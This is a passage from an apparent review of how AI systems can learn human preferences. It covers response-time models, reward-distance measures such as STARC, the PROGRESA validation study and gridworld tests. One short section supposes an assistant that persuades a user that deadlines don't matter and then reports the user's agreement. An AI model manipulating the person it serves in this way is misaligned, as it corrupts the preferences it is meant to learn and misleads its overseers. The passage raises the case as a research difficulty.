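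This approach still relies on the drift-diffusion formulas. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that the same person tends to answer faster when the preference is stronger. Their method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. The model assigns each comparison a strength s, the score of the chosen option minus the score of the other, and the probability that a comparison comes next in the order is

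exp(s) / Σ exp(s), where the sum runs over the comparisons not yet placed.

An artificial item with a strength of 0 always comes last, which pushes the model to score chosen options above rejected ones. Suppose someone makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If the model gives the faster choice a strength of 1.7 and the slower one 0.5, the observed order has a probability of 42%. Reversing the strengths lowers the probability to 17%, so training favours the first set of scores. With one comparison in the list, the method reduces to the usual comparison model, so it can also use choices with no recorded time.

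### People who want different things

These methods assume that everyone has the same reward function. Suppose instead that seven in ten labellers slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and three in ten strongly prefer answer B (v = −2). The average is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B. But with a = 1, A gets 52% of the votes, and collecting more votes would not change this. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives about 0.04, which still favours A, because the rule does not hold for a mixture of v values.

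Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each vote by its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting under which a person's weighted votes average exactly v. When a = 1, a vote after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one after 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one after 2 has a weight of 0.004. As the number of labellers grows, the average weighted vote in the example approaches −0.25. The method works even if every labeller is anonymous and votes only once.

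The weights depend on the boundary, which the algorithm must also estimate. It uses

a ≈ −ln(average of exp(−λT)) / √(2λ), for a large λ.

At a large λ, only the fastest responses contribute much to the average. A high boundary makes very fast responses rare whatever people prefer, so the frequency of these responses reveals the boundary. Comparing the averages at λ and 4λ reduces the error further.

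Their target is the population's average utility, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Choosing that target is a normative assumption. Measuring it also requires the noise and the boundary to be the same for everyone, because otherwise a labeller who answers faster than another may not have a stronger preference.

A machine may also have to predict the choices of someone whose preferences are unlike any in its training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a new person's next choice from some of their earlier ones, without further training. They proved that one simple transformer can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples.

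This is because the network averages the choices and then applies a fixed multiplier. With one feature and a = 1, the mean choice is 0.46 for a person with v = 0.5 and 0.96 for a person with v = 2. A multiplier of 1.08 gives the right answer for the first person, but it gives about 1.04 instead of 2 for the second. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time first gives 0.5 and 2, so one multiplier works for both. With several features, such errors can distort the features' relative weights and so lead to wrong predictions about which option the person prefers.

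Sun and colleagues say in their introduction that adapting from choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers, but their theorem covers only a single-layer transformer with simplified attention. The limit comes from that network rather than the choices, because fitting the usual comparison model separately to enough of one person's choices recovers the weights, as Sawarni and colleagues' formulas imply. The positive result for response times also depends on a demanding condition. The method must average the choices and times of many people who share the new person's reward function, because a single choice divided by a single time is a biased estimate.

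### Tests on simulated and human choices

In every experiment in the table, the times have the same source as the choices.

| Study and task | Source of choices and times | Measure | Choices only | With times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues, artificial options | Simulated | Squared error in rewards | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial options | Simulated | Correct predictions | 76.3% | 77.7% |
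| Kaufmann and colleagues, chatbot answers | 227 crowdworkers | Correct predictions | Baseline | No improvement |
| Echenique and colleagues, money now or later | 98 people | Similarity to the target (maximum 1) | 0.993–0.994 | 0.998 |
| Sun and colleagues, artificial options | Simulated | Correct predictions for unfamiliar people | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, food | 42 people | Correct predictions for unfamiliar people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

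Sawarni and colleagues also tested their method on a public collection of about 500,000 images made from written prompts. The images and prompts were real, but the rewards came from an existing scoring model, and the researchers used them to simulate both the choices and the response times. The new method had the lowest error, as expected when the data follow the formulas it assumes. In the experiment in the table, halving the error in the rewards reduced the loss from choosing worse options by only 18%. Picking the better of two options requires only knowing which is better, and choices already show that fairly well.

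The gain in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation was small because individual response times in the drift-diffusion model are very noisy. When they simulated times that tracked the strength of preference exactly, apart from differences in speed between groups, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1%.

Their test on chatbot answers is the closest to how developers train language models, and it is the only one where response times didn't help. The crowdworkers also rated each answer in several categories, stated how strong their preference was and justified it, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Using agreement among four annotators instead of response times raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The ranking method can therefore benefit from information about preference strength, but these times didn't provide it.

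The two successful human tests involved much simpler choices. In one, people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of a day to a year. Echenique and colleagues pooled the choices without names and tried to recover the average weights people gave to money and delay. The similarity scores correspond to errors in direction of about 4 degrees when response times were used and 6 to 7 degrees when they weren't. Both errors are small, and the target was an average of estimates from each person's choices, so this is weak evidence about what people wanted.

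In the other test, people chose between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small and now old language model, up to 16 choices made by people whose data was left out of its training. Including response times improved its accuracy by 7.4 points with 16 examples, but by only 2.4 with four. This test provides better evidence because the researchers checked the predictions against real choices. The dataset also contains eye movements, which they did not use.

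### Other reasons for a slow or quick answer

A labeller may take longer to choose between two long answers because there is more to read. In the drift-diffusion model, this reading time is non-decision time, which comes before the evidence starts to build up. Sawarni and colleagues subtract a known constant for it and argue that a small error in the constant has only a second-order effect. That doesn't seem to follow if the predicted times come from the same records, because the error then affects both T and t. It cancels in T − t but remains in t. If v is 2 and the subtracted reading time is 0.05 too short, the estimate of v falls to about 1.81.

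Echenique and colleagues can estimate a constant reading time from the data, using three values of λ. For texts of different lengths, they suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty. They leave for future work reading times that vary randomly or between people. Kaufmann and colleagues compared crowdworkers' times only among texts of similar length, but this wasn't enough to make the times useful. Sun and colleagues' model doesn't include reading time.

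Distraction can make a strong preference look weak. If someone who clearly prefers one answer stops to make coffee, the long response time suggests near indifference. Ranking comparisons by response time limits the error, because a ten-minute pause can only move a comparison to the bottom of the list. For their general guarantees, Sawarni and colleagues cap the effect of very long times. Echenique and colleagues give very slow votes almost no weight, so the pause doesn't distort other votes, but the distracted person's own preference is almost ignored.

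Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) model distraction directly in *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*. Their simulated person switches between an engaged state and a lapsed one. In the engaged state, v is proportional to the difference between the rewards the person has learned to expect from the two options. In the lapsed state, v is 0 and the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, so the person is equally likely to choose either option. The algorithm uses the sequence of choices and response times to estimate which state the person was in on each trial.

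They applied the model to people with major depression and to healthy volunteers. Each person had 200 trials to identify cartoon faces by the length of the mouth, and correct answers for one of the two faces earned rewards more often. The patients were engaged less of the time, and took longer to decide when they were engaged. Measures of brain activity were associated with people's decisions in the engaged state but not in the lapsed one, which is some evidence that the distinction is real. A reward-learning algorithm could use the same approach to give less weight to choices made during lapses. But it would need a long series of choices by each person, which anonymous votes don't provide.

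Bian and colleagues also note that abnormally short response times may come from inattention. This is a problem for Echenique and colleagues' method, which gives the fastest votes the most weight. Random clicks would fall on each answer equally often and cancel out on average, but they would add a lot of noise. They would also make the whole group look less cautious than it is, because the method estimates the boundary from the fastest responses.

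Real differences in caution cause a similar problem. If people have different boundaries, Echenique and colleagues' estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group, however few people have it. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as the users of one interface. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid estimating boundaries by ranking each person's times separately. In their drift-diffusion simulation, ranking everyone's times together reduced accuracy to 69.9%, worse than ignoring the times.

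Labellers who earn a fixed amount per answer have a reason to hurry, which the model represents as a lower boundary, a. If the strength of preference, v, is 1, a labeller with a = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. With a = 0.5, the labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units. An algorithm that still assumes a = 1 would underestimate v as 0.5 if it used only the hurried choices, but would overestimate v as 2 if it divided choices by times.

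If the labeller hurries equally throughout, every estimated difference in value grows by the same factor, and the ranking of answers doesn't change. The greater risk is that people speed up as they get tired or bored, which makes later comparisons seem to show stronger preferences. Ranking times within a session, as Kaufmann and colleagues suggest, would reduce this effect but not remove it. None of the reward-learning experiments above varied people's pay to measure this effect.

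People can also answer quickly and confidently when they are wrong. In the Linda problem, someone who finds it obvious that Linda is a feminist bank teller may answer immediately, and under the drift-diffusion model, that speed implies a strong preference for the wrong answer. The late-starting student may choose the week of rest over the week of writing without hesitation. The speed shows how large the difference between the options seemed to the student, but not whether a bad forecast made it seem that large.

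## How a definition of preference can be validated

When the student chooses the week of rest without hesitating, the choice may reflect a taste or a bad forecast. Anyone who proposes a definition of preference has to show that it sorts such cases correctly. This involves three separate questions: whether the model predicts what people choose, whether the algorithm recovers the reward function behind the choices, and whether the person would call the result their preference.

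A definition can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The Boltzmann model predicts nine late starts out of ten, which is exactly right. If a programmer writes a simulated student who wants to miss deadlines and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the algorithm will also infer that preference correctly. But a real student who read the inferred reward function would say it was the opposite of what they want. The same student might agree with the description "wants to finish on time", which on its own predicts the wrong start dates.

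### Choices the model has not seen

The simplest test is to fit a model to some of a person's choices and predict the rest. Rawat and Rust describe an early success with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, where an IRL algorithm correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes researchers had held back. A result like this shows that the model has found patterns that hold beyond its training data.

Predicting a person's behavior accurately doesn't show which part of it reflects what the person wants. A definition of preference as whatever a person usually does would predict a driver's next trip well, but it would also imply that a driver who always misses the same turning wants to miss it. In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the algorithm that made the best predictions inferred worthless rewards.

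### Choices after the incentives change

A harder test is to change the situation. A model that has separated people's wants from their circumstances should predict what they will do when only the circumstances change. Rawat and Rust's survey (August 2026) cites a case where a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted the response of a treated group. Todd and Wolpin described the original study in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003) and published the final version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

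In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. A random draw assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. A family's payments averaged about a quarter of its income. Todd and Wolpin modelled a married couple who repeatedly decide whether to have another child, and whether each older child will go to school, work for pay or stay at home. The couple care about their children, the children's schooling and free time, and what the family can buy. Todd and Wolpin estimated how much couples care about each of these from families who had received no payments, either because they lived in control villages or because the programme had not yet started.

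No family in these data had ever received a school subsidy, so the model's predictions about subsidies had to be based on children's wages. If a child could earn 100 pesos by working but would bring in a subsidy of 40 by attending school, the family gives up 60 pesos by choosing school. A family without a subsidy gives up the same amount if its child could earn 60. The choices families make at different wages can therefore show how they would respond to a subsidy.

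For subsidised children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rates were within 1 percentage point of the actual rates (74.9% against 74.4% for girls, and 77.1% against 76.3% for boys). Agreement this close is partly luck, because with only 223 girls and 262 boys in these groups, chance alone would typically shift each rate by nearly 3 points. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the prediction was 6 points too low for girls and about 4 points too high for boys. For children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, the prediction was 7 to 8 points too high.

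The change in attendance is a stricter test than the level. For girls, the model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by about 10 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the comparison. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. The model could still get the boys' final attendance right because it tended to underpredict attendance among unsubsidised children by a few points.

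Even so, this is much better evidence than an ordinary forecast. Todd and Wolpin contrast it with an earlier study that fitted a model to young men's jobs up to age 26 and forecast their jobs up to 44. Jobs change steadily with age, so a model that includes this trend may forecast well even if it is wrong about how people decide, but it is more likely to fail when predicting how they respond to a new subsidy.

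For the test, Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family's choice in the same way as a peso of wages. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009) lets the two effects differ, but this requires data from families who have already received the subsidy.

A false definition of preference could still pass this test. The couple in the model value schooling directly, and the model has no separate term for their beliefs about how it will affect the child later. Suppose some parents keep their daughter out of secondary school because they wrongly think it won't raise her earnings. In the model, this would appear as a weak taste for schooling. The model would still predict their response to a subsidy, because the subsidy doesn't change their belief. Its predictions would fail only if someone told them the true figures. The sign-flipped planner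 would pass even then, because it matches the person's behaviour in every situation.

### Rewards that the researcher wrote

In a simulation, the researcher writes a reward function and a planner, generates behaviour from them, and checks whether the algorithm recovers the known reward function. Success shows that the behaviour contains enough information to identify the reward and that the algorithm can extract it, provided that people decide in the same way as the simulated person.

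The near-optimal definition passes this test whenever the simulated people are Boltzmann choosers, because the researcher built the definition into them. The test is harder when simulated people plan in ways the algorithm doesn't expect, as Shah and colleagues' biased demonstrators do. But the researcher still decides which part of the program to call the reward.

Another approach is to train a machine on the inferred reward function and see how well it performs. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Success of this kind shows that the reward function is good enough for the task. But a definition can pass this test while leaving out something the person cares about,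 if what it includes usually leads to the same actions. For instance, a definition that counted only travel time would do well wherever the fastest road was also the safest.

Changing the task can reveal some of these errors. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely after researchers disabled two of its legs. Another robot, trained on a reward function that researchers had separated from the effects of its original body, developed a new crawling gait instead. Testing the robots only with all four legs working might not have revealed this difference.

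A low score is also hard to interpret. A machine may do badly because the inferred reward is wrong or because its training failed, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). Training a machine for every candidate reward function also takes a lot of computation.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If the true reward function is known, a researcher can compare the inferred one with it directly. The Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in reward, can be badly misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces an enormous distance but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs are very close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

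Skalse and colleagues designed a family of measures, called STARC, that ignore three kinds of difference:

- **Scale.** One reward function is a positive multiple of the other.
- **Potential shaping.** Give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. Along any route these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy.
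- **Redistribution over outcomes.** If a move succeeds half the time, paying 2 for each success is worth the same on average as paying 1 for each attempt.

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only in these ways.

For example, suppose a wheelchair can be in a shady room or a sunny one, and has two buttons, "stay" and "cross". The true reward function pays 1 for each turn that ends in the sunny room, and γ is 0.5. The first step in one STARC measure is to replace each reward with

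c(s, a) = R(s, a) − V(s) + γ·V(next state),

where V(s) is the total discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy. (If moves have uncertain results, the formula uses averages.) Let the fixed policy be to press "stay" every turn. Under the true reward function, V is then 0 in the shady room and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in the sunny one. Crossing to the sunny room gets 1 − 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, crossing back gets 0 − 2 + 0 = −2, and staying gets 0 in either room.

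The second step divides these numbers by their overall length, √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, which removes the scale and leaves 0.71 and −0.71. The third step calculates the ordinary distance between the results for two reward functions. That distance is between 0 and 2.

| Reward function | Values of c for crossing to the sunny room and back | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance from the truth |
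|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: 1 for each turn that ends in the sunny room | 2, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 for crossing to the sunny room, −20 for crossing back | 20, −20 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Truth, minus 0.5 for each crossing | 1.5, −2.5 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Truth with every sign reversed | −2, 2 | 2.83 | 2 |

By ordinary distance, the reversed reward function is about ten times closer to the true one than the function that rewards crossing. STARC correctly reverses this order, because the function that rewards crossing differs from the true one only by potential shaping and scale, so a machine would behave equally well under either. Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret from optimising one reward function instead of the other.

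An earlier measure, EPIC, ignores differences in scale and potential shaping but not redistribution over outcomes. It doesn't use the environment's transition rule, which helps when the rule is unknown. However, it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as Skalse and colleagues define it.

A STARC distance of zero is a guarantee for only one environment. The second reward function in the table might reward pressing "cross" in the shady room rather than arriving in the sunny one. If someone swapped the wires, as with the joystick in the corridor, a machine with this reward function would stay in the shady room, pressing "cross" for 20 points a turn. A definition can therefore pass the distance test even if it represents a liking for sunshine as a liking for pressing buttons. The test also requires the true reward function, so it can't be applied to people whose wants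 nobody has written down.

### What other people infer

With real people, one possible standard is the preferences that other people would infer from the same choices. Evans and colleagues used this in their restaurant study. Jern, Lucas and Kemp tested it on many more choices in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017). They proposed that observers assume a chooser follows something like the Boltzmann formula, then work backwards from the choice to the preference.

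In the first experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed the options a person had and the one they chose, which always included an item called X. The options were bags of candy for half the students and sets of electric shocks for the rest. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it. Choosing X alone over four other single candies is good evidence of liking X, but choosing a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy is poor evidence, because almost anyone would do that.

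The researchers compared the average rankings with several rules. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders were identical.

| Rule for ranking the choices | Candy | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of X, working back from the choice | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How surprising the choice is | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| How likely the choice would be if X were the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |

The first rule did this well, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to the students' answers. They also predicted the rankings from ten features of each choice, such as the number of items the person gave up. On choices left out of the fitting, this model reached 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. A version that penalised large weights reached 0.85 for candy and 0.88 for shocks.

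The evidence is weaker for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students in that group, a single feature matched their rankings better than the model did, although the best feature varied from student to student. Observers may use simpler rules to reason about unpleasant options, and different observers may use different rules.

The second experiment, run online with 160 people, included a case that an earlier theory couldn't settle. Lee takes a bag with candies X and A, and passes up two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and passes up two bags with one candy each. Lee gave up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but he may have chosen his bag partly for A. The model predicted that people would see Rachel's choice as slightly stronger evidence of liking X, and they did.

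The third experiment tested whether observers expect people always to choose the best option. Suppose a candy is worth either 1 or 2 to someone, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so its expected value is 1.40. If the person takes candy X over candy A once, the model's estimate of X's value rises to 1.51. A second identical choice raises it to 1.61, because the first might have been a fluke. If people always chose the best option, the second choice would add no evidence. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of cases that would give equal evidence about X under that assumption. In all eight pairs, participants judged on average that one case gave more evidence than the other, as the model predicted.

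So the participants did not expect perfect maximisers, but that doesn't mean they expected mistakes. Jern and colleagues suggest that choices may look random because of hidden reasons, such as wanting variety or counting calories. An observer who puts a random-looking choice down to error could give the same answers in this experiment as one who puts it down to a hidden reason.

Agreement with observers shows that a definition captures how people ordinarily interpret choices, but those interpretations may be wrong. Nobody could have checked them here, because the choosers were imaginary. Observers may also share an error. Jern and colleagues cite a study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's own opinions of political candidates influenced their judgements of what other voters thought, even voters who had chosen differently. A definition that partly attributed the observers' own tastes to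 everyone else could therefore agree with observers better than a correct one.

### What the person says

The third question is whether the person would call the result their preference, and a conversation seems enough to answer it. A researcher could ask the student which description is right, "likes working through the night" or "underestimates how long papers take". If the student chooses the second, the researcher has evidence against the Boltzmann reading that no record of start dates could provide.

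But what people say they want is not stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, which is a serious problem when the task is to separate biases from wants. The student, for example, may sincerely insist that last month's delay was bad luck.

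A definition could also pass this test by flattering people. If it gave everyone the wants of a generous, hard-working person, many people would probably accept that description of themselves, whether or not it was true. It would help to ask about particular decisions, vary the order of the questions, and repeat them on another day.

It is harder to guard against a machine that changes the person's answer. An assistant could persuade the student that deadlines don't matter, and then correctly report that the student agrees. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining such manipulation as pushing a person towards situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function, but applying this definition requires already knowing that reward function.

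### The circularity problem

The same difficulty affects any attempt to validate a definition of preference. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. To check that a definition identifies what a person really prefers, we have to compare its answer with what the person really prefers.
2. That comparison needs a standard, meaning some other way to find out what the person prefers.
3. Behaviour alone can't provide the standard, because every reward function is compatible with it.
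4. The standard must therefore include a judgement about which parts of the behaviour reflect wants and which reflect mistakes.
5. The definition was supposed to provide that judgement.

Checking a definition against a standard proves little if the standard is unreliable, and if the standard is reliable, it seems we could use it instead of the definition. Armstrong and Mindermann ran into this problem with the reasonable planner-reward pair, which they could describe only as the one that matches human judgement. They observed that a formal definition of this pair would probably already solve the problem of finding it, because an algorithm could search for the pair that best satisfied the definition.

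The first four premises are hard to deny. The last step is weaker, because a standard can be reliable in some cases without being a general rule. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks, and linguists test proposed rules against those judgements. A definition of preference could likewise be tested on clear cases and then used on unclear ones. Whether this works depends on where the clear cases come from and how wide a range they cover.

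### Replies, tried on anchoring and addiction

One reply is that people's shared judgements provide clear cases for testing a definition. This works well for anchoring on a social security number, which Armstrong expected almost everyone to call a bias. People can reject a definition that classifies it as a taste without having a complete theory of preference. However, their judgements settle only whether a bid should be corrected up or down, because people have no shared sense of how many euros the number added to a particular bid.

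Addiction is a harder case. Jern and colleagues' participants took repeated choices of candy as evidence of a stronger preference. Observers who judged cigarette purchases the same way would infer that a smoker who buys a packet every day has a very strong preference for smoking. Observers who know about addiction might discount the purchases, but they could disagree about how much. Their judgement would then depend on a theory of addiction, which would need its own defence.

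A second reply relies on several tests agreeing. Suppose a false definition has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share a weakness, it could be as high as 20%. In the case of anchoring, observers and bidders would probably both call the effect of the number a mistake. But they have similar ideas about what a price should depend on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Predicting the bids doesn't help to distinguish a biased bidder from one who enjoys naming a price near the number, because both would bid alike. Explaining the effect to the bidders and letting them change their bids would be more informative, since a bidder who enjoys naming such a price would have no reason to change it.

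The tests can disagree in cases of addiction. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day, buy fewer when the price rises, and say that they want to stop. A model that treats smoking as a taste could predict both the daily purchases and the response to the price, and the smoker would still reject it. The disagreement shows that the purchases don't reflect everything the smoker wants, but, as with Sotala's addict, someone still has to decide whether the craving or the wish to stop counts as the preference.

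The third reply is that a definition only has to be useful for a stated purpose. Todd and Wolpin used their model to compare subsidy plans, and found that making larger payments, but only for sixth grade and above, would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same total cost. For this purpose the model only has to predict attendance, so it doesn't matter if some of the tastes it estimates are really parents' beliefs. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about new situations remain correct even when the data don't fully determine the rewards.

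A definition used only for prediction avoids the circle. An auctioneer forecasting bids can treat the effect of an anchor as either a bias or a taste, and a finance ministry can forecast cigarette sales without deciding what smokers really want. But an assistant that shops for a smoker has to decide whether to buy cigarettes, and it can't call either decision more useful without some view of what would be good for the smoker. The smoker could settle this by telling the assistant in advance never to buy them, even if asked. An assistant that then refused a later request would be treating the earlier instruction as the smoker's preference and the request as a mistake.

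## What gridworlds can test

Researchers often test preference-learning algorithms in gridworlds, partly because whoever programs a simulated smoker decides what the smoker wants and can check the algorithm's answer against it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why real people are a poor substitute. Researchers can't choose which biases a person has, and most people have several. Researchers also can't check what an algorithm infers about a real person's preferences. If they asked volunteers to write down their own reward functions, they would have to assume that the volunteers' biases had not affected what they wrote.

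Exact planning also takes little computation in a small grid, so researchers can use it to rule out a badly trained planner as the cause of a wrong answer. In Shah and colleagues' 14-by-14 grids, comparison with an exact planner showed that the learned planner was a large source of error.

A grid also lets researchers add one bias at a time. For each bias, Chan and colleagues changed one part of value iteration, the standard calculation of the best policy. Shrinking the weight on later rewards produces short-sightedness, and exaggerating losses produces loss aversion. To make a walker overestimate its control, they changed the probabilities it assigns to where each move will lead. On their icy 5-by-5 grid, a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a walker that expects to succeed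 97% of the time.

In a gridworld, a biased walker can reveal more about its preferences than a perfect planner. In one layout, the larger prize is worth 4 and lies beyond a hole. A perfect planner walks around the hole to reach it, whether the smaller prize is worth 0 or 1. A walker that looks only five moves ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth 1, so its path shows whether the smaller prize has any value.

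Observing the walker's behaviour helps the algorithm only if it accounts for the walker's short sight. If it assumes Boltzmann choice instead, it could do worse than if it ignored the behaviour altogether. A drawing of the grid makes the error easy to see. The walker goes to the nearer prize because the farther one is out of view, and the algorithm infers that the nearer prize is worth almost as much as the farther one.

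*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares small environments to unit tests, the quick checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. In one of its tasks, an agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each move earns a reward of 1 in one version and -1 in the other. Two implementations of an imitation algorithm called GAIL tended to prolong the episode in both versions, so they matched the expert when the reward was positive and did worse than random when it was negative. A third tended to stop early and had the opposite results. In a larger task, either flaw could be mistaken for skill if it happened to suit the goal.

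### A worked test with one wall

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an algorithm can distinguish short-sightedness from a weak desire. The grid has two rows of five cells. In the lower row, there is a snack at the left end and a meal at the right end, and the walker starts in the middle. A wall on the right of the starting cell lets the walker reach the meal only through the upper row. Each move loses the walker 1 point, the snack is worth 4 and the meal is worth 10. Eating either ends the walk.

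The snack is two moves away, so going there earns 4 − 2 = 2. The meal is four moves away and earns 10 − 4 = 6. The demonstrator is built with one bias. They look only three moves ahead, and look again after every move. They see the snack but not the meal, so they go left toward the snack. After one move the meal is five moves away, so it never comes into view. Someone who considers the whole route but values the meal at only 3 would take the same path.

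Two algorithms estimate m, the value of the meal, given all the other rewards. The near-optimal algorithm assumes that the walker considers both complete routes and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula. The foresight algorithm uses the same formula but also infers whether the walker looks three moves ahead or considers the whole route.

In the first phase, the demonstrator walks to the snack ten times. The near-optimal algorithm infers that m is below 6. The foresight algorithm should remain unsure about m, because a short-sighted walker would take the snack whatever the meal was worth. If it becomes confident that m is high, that counts against it, because nothing in the walks supports that conclusion.

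In the second phase, the researcher removes the wall and moves the start one cell to the left. The meal is now three moves away and in view, so the demonstrator goes there and earns 7 instead of the 3 it would get from the snack.

Removing the wall without moving the start would not be enough. It would bring the meal two moves closer, which could change the choice of a far-sighted person who valued the meal at 5. Moving the start cancels this advantage. For anyone who considers the whole route, the difference in value between the meal and the snack is the same in both layouts:

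- with the wall: (m − 4) − (4 − 2) = m − 6
- without the wall: (m − 3) − (4 − 1) = m − 6.

The near-optimal algorithm must therefore predict the same proportion of trips to the meal in both phases, whatever the values of m and β.

| Walker | With the wall | Without the wall, new start |
|---|---|---|
| Looks three moves ahead, values the meal at 10 | Snack | Meal |
| Considers the whole route, values the meal at 3 | Snack | Snack |
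| Considers the whole route, values the meal at 10 | Meal | Meal |

After ten walks in each phase, a machine that plans perfectly uses each algorithm's inferred m to fetch lunch with the wall back in place, and the test measures the machine's regret. The walks include ten trips to each destination, so the near-optimal algorithm's best estimate is m = 6, which makes the two lunches equally good. If its machine picks one at random, the average regret is 2, because fetching the snack loses 4 points half the time. The foresight algorithm can explain all 20 walks by short sight and a value above 6, so its machine fetches the meal and its regret is zero.

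This test alone would favour an algorithm that attributed every choice to short-sightedness. The researcher should therefore repeat it with the far-sighted walker who values the meal at 3 and takes the snack in both phases. If the foresight algorithm still sends its machine for the meal, the regret is 3, which counts against the algorithm.

An algorithm can achieve zero regret with a wrong model of the person. A far-sighted walker who wants the meal but believes the upper row is closed would behave like the short-sighted one in both phases. The foresight algorithm would then correctly infer that the walker wants the meal, but mistake the false belief for short-sightedness. To tell the two walkers apart, the researcher could put the wall back and tell the walker that the upper row is open. The misinformed walker would go to the meal, while the short-sighted one would still take the snack.

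### Letting the algorithm choose the walls

Here the researcher worked out which wall to move, but an algorithm can do this too. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a hypothetical experimenter who builds walls to learn what each cell of a maze is worth to an agent. In its simulations, even the best of 1,300 ways of learning from a single maze left a large error. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used mazes with rewarding goals and strips of lava. Its algorithm chose each new maze using its current estimates and located every strip after three rounds of two walks each, and random mazes were not an adequate substitute for the chosen ones.

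In Villin and colleagues' set of 100 mazes, an algorithm that chose the most informative maze for each walk did as well after 20 walks as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. But their simulated demonstrator decides exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the mazes only have to distinguish one reward function from another. Distinguishing a want from a bias, as in the lunch test, requires layouts where different planners take different routes.

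### Reading preferences from an agent's internal state

Gridworlds also make it easy to look inside an agent that shares its environment with a simulated human. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tests whether an agent pursuing its own goal also learns what the human wants. The agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, the human gets angry and starts taking apples from it. Another button turns on an electric fence, which reduces the agent's reward at every step but scares the human away when they reach for an apple. The best plan is to turn on the fence just before the human gets angry, so the agent has to track the human's mood.

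Wichers recorded the agent's activations, which are the outputs of its network's last hidden layer for each image of the grid. He trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was satisfied. He scored them by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen satisfied case a higher score than a randomly chosen dissatisfied one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

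| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
| The image of the grid | 0.80 |
| The agent's estimates of how much reward each action would lead to | 0.79 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| A compressed version of the image | 0.60 |

The most useful comparison is with the agent that lost nothing, which saw the same kind of images but had no reason to track the human's mood. Its activations were no better than the raw image. The advantage therefore seems to come from the agent's need to anticipate the human, not just from a trained network's ability to process images well.

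The experiment still relies on labels for the hardest part of the problem. The activations contain information about the human's mood, but the classifier learns which moods count as satisfaction from the 50 labeled examples. The simulated human also has no biases, so the classifier never has to distinguish what the human wants from the human's mistakes.

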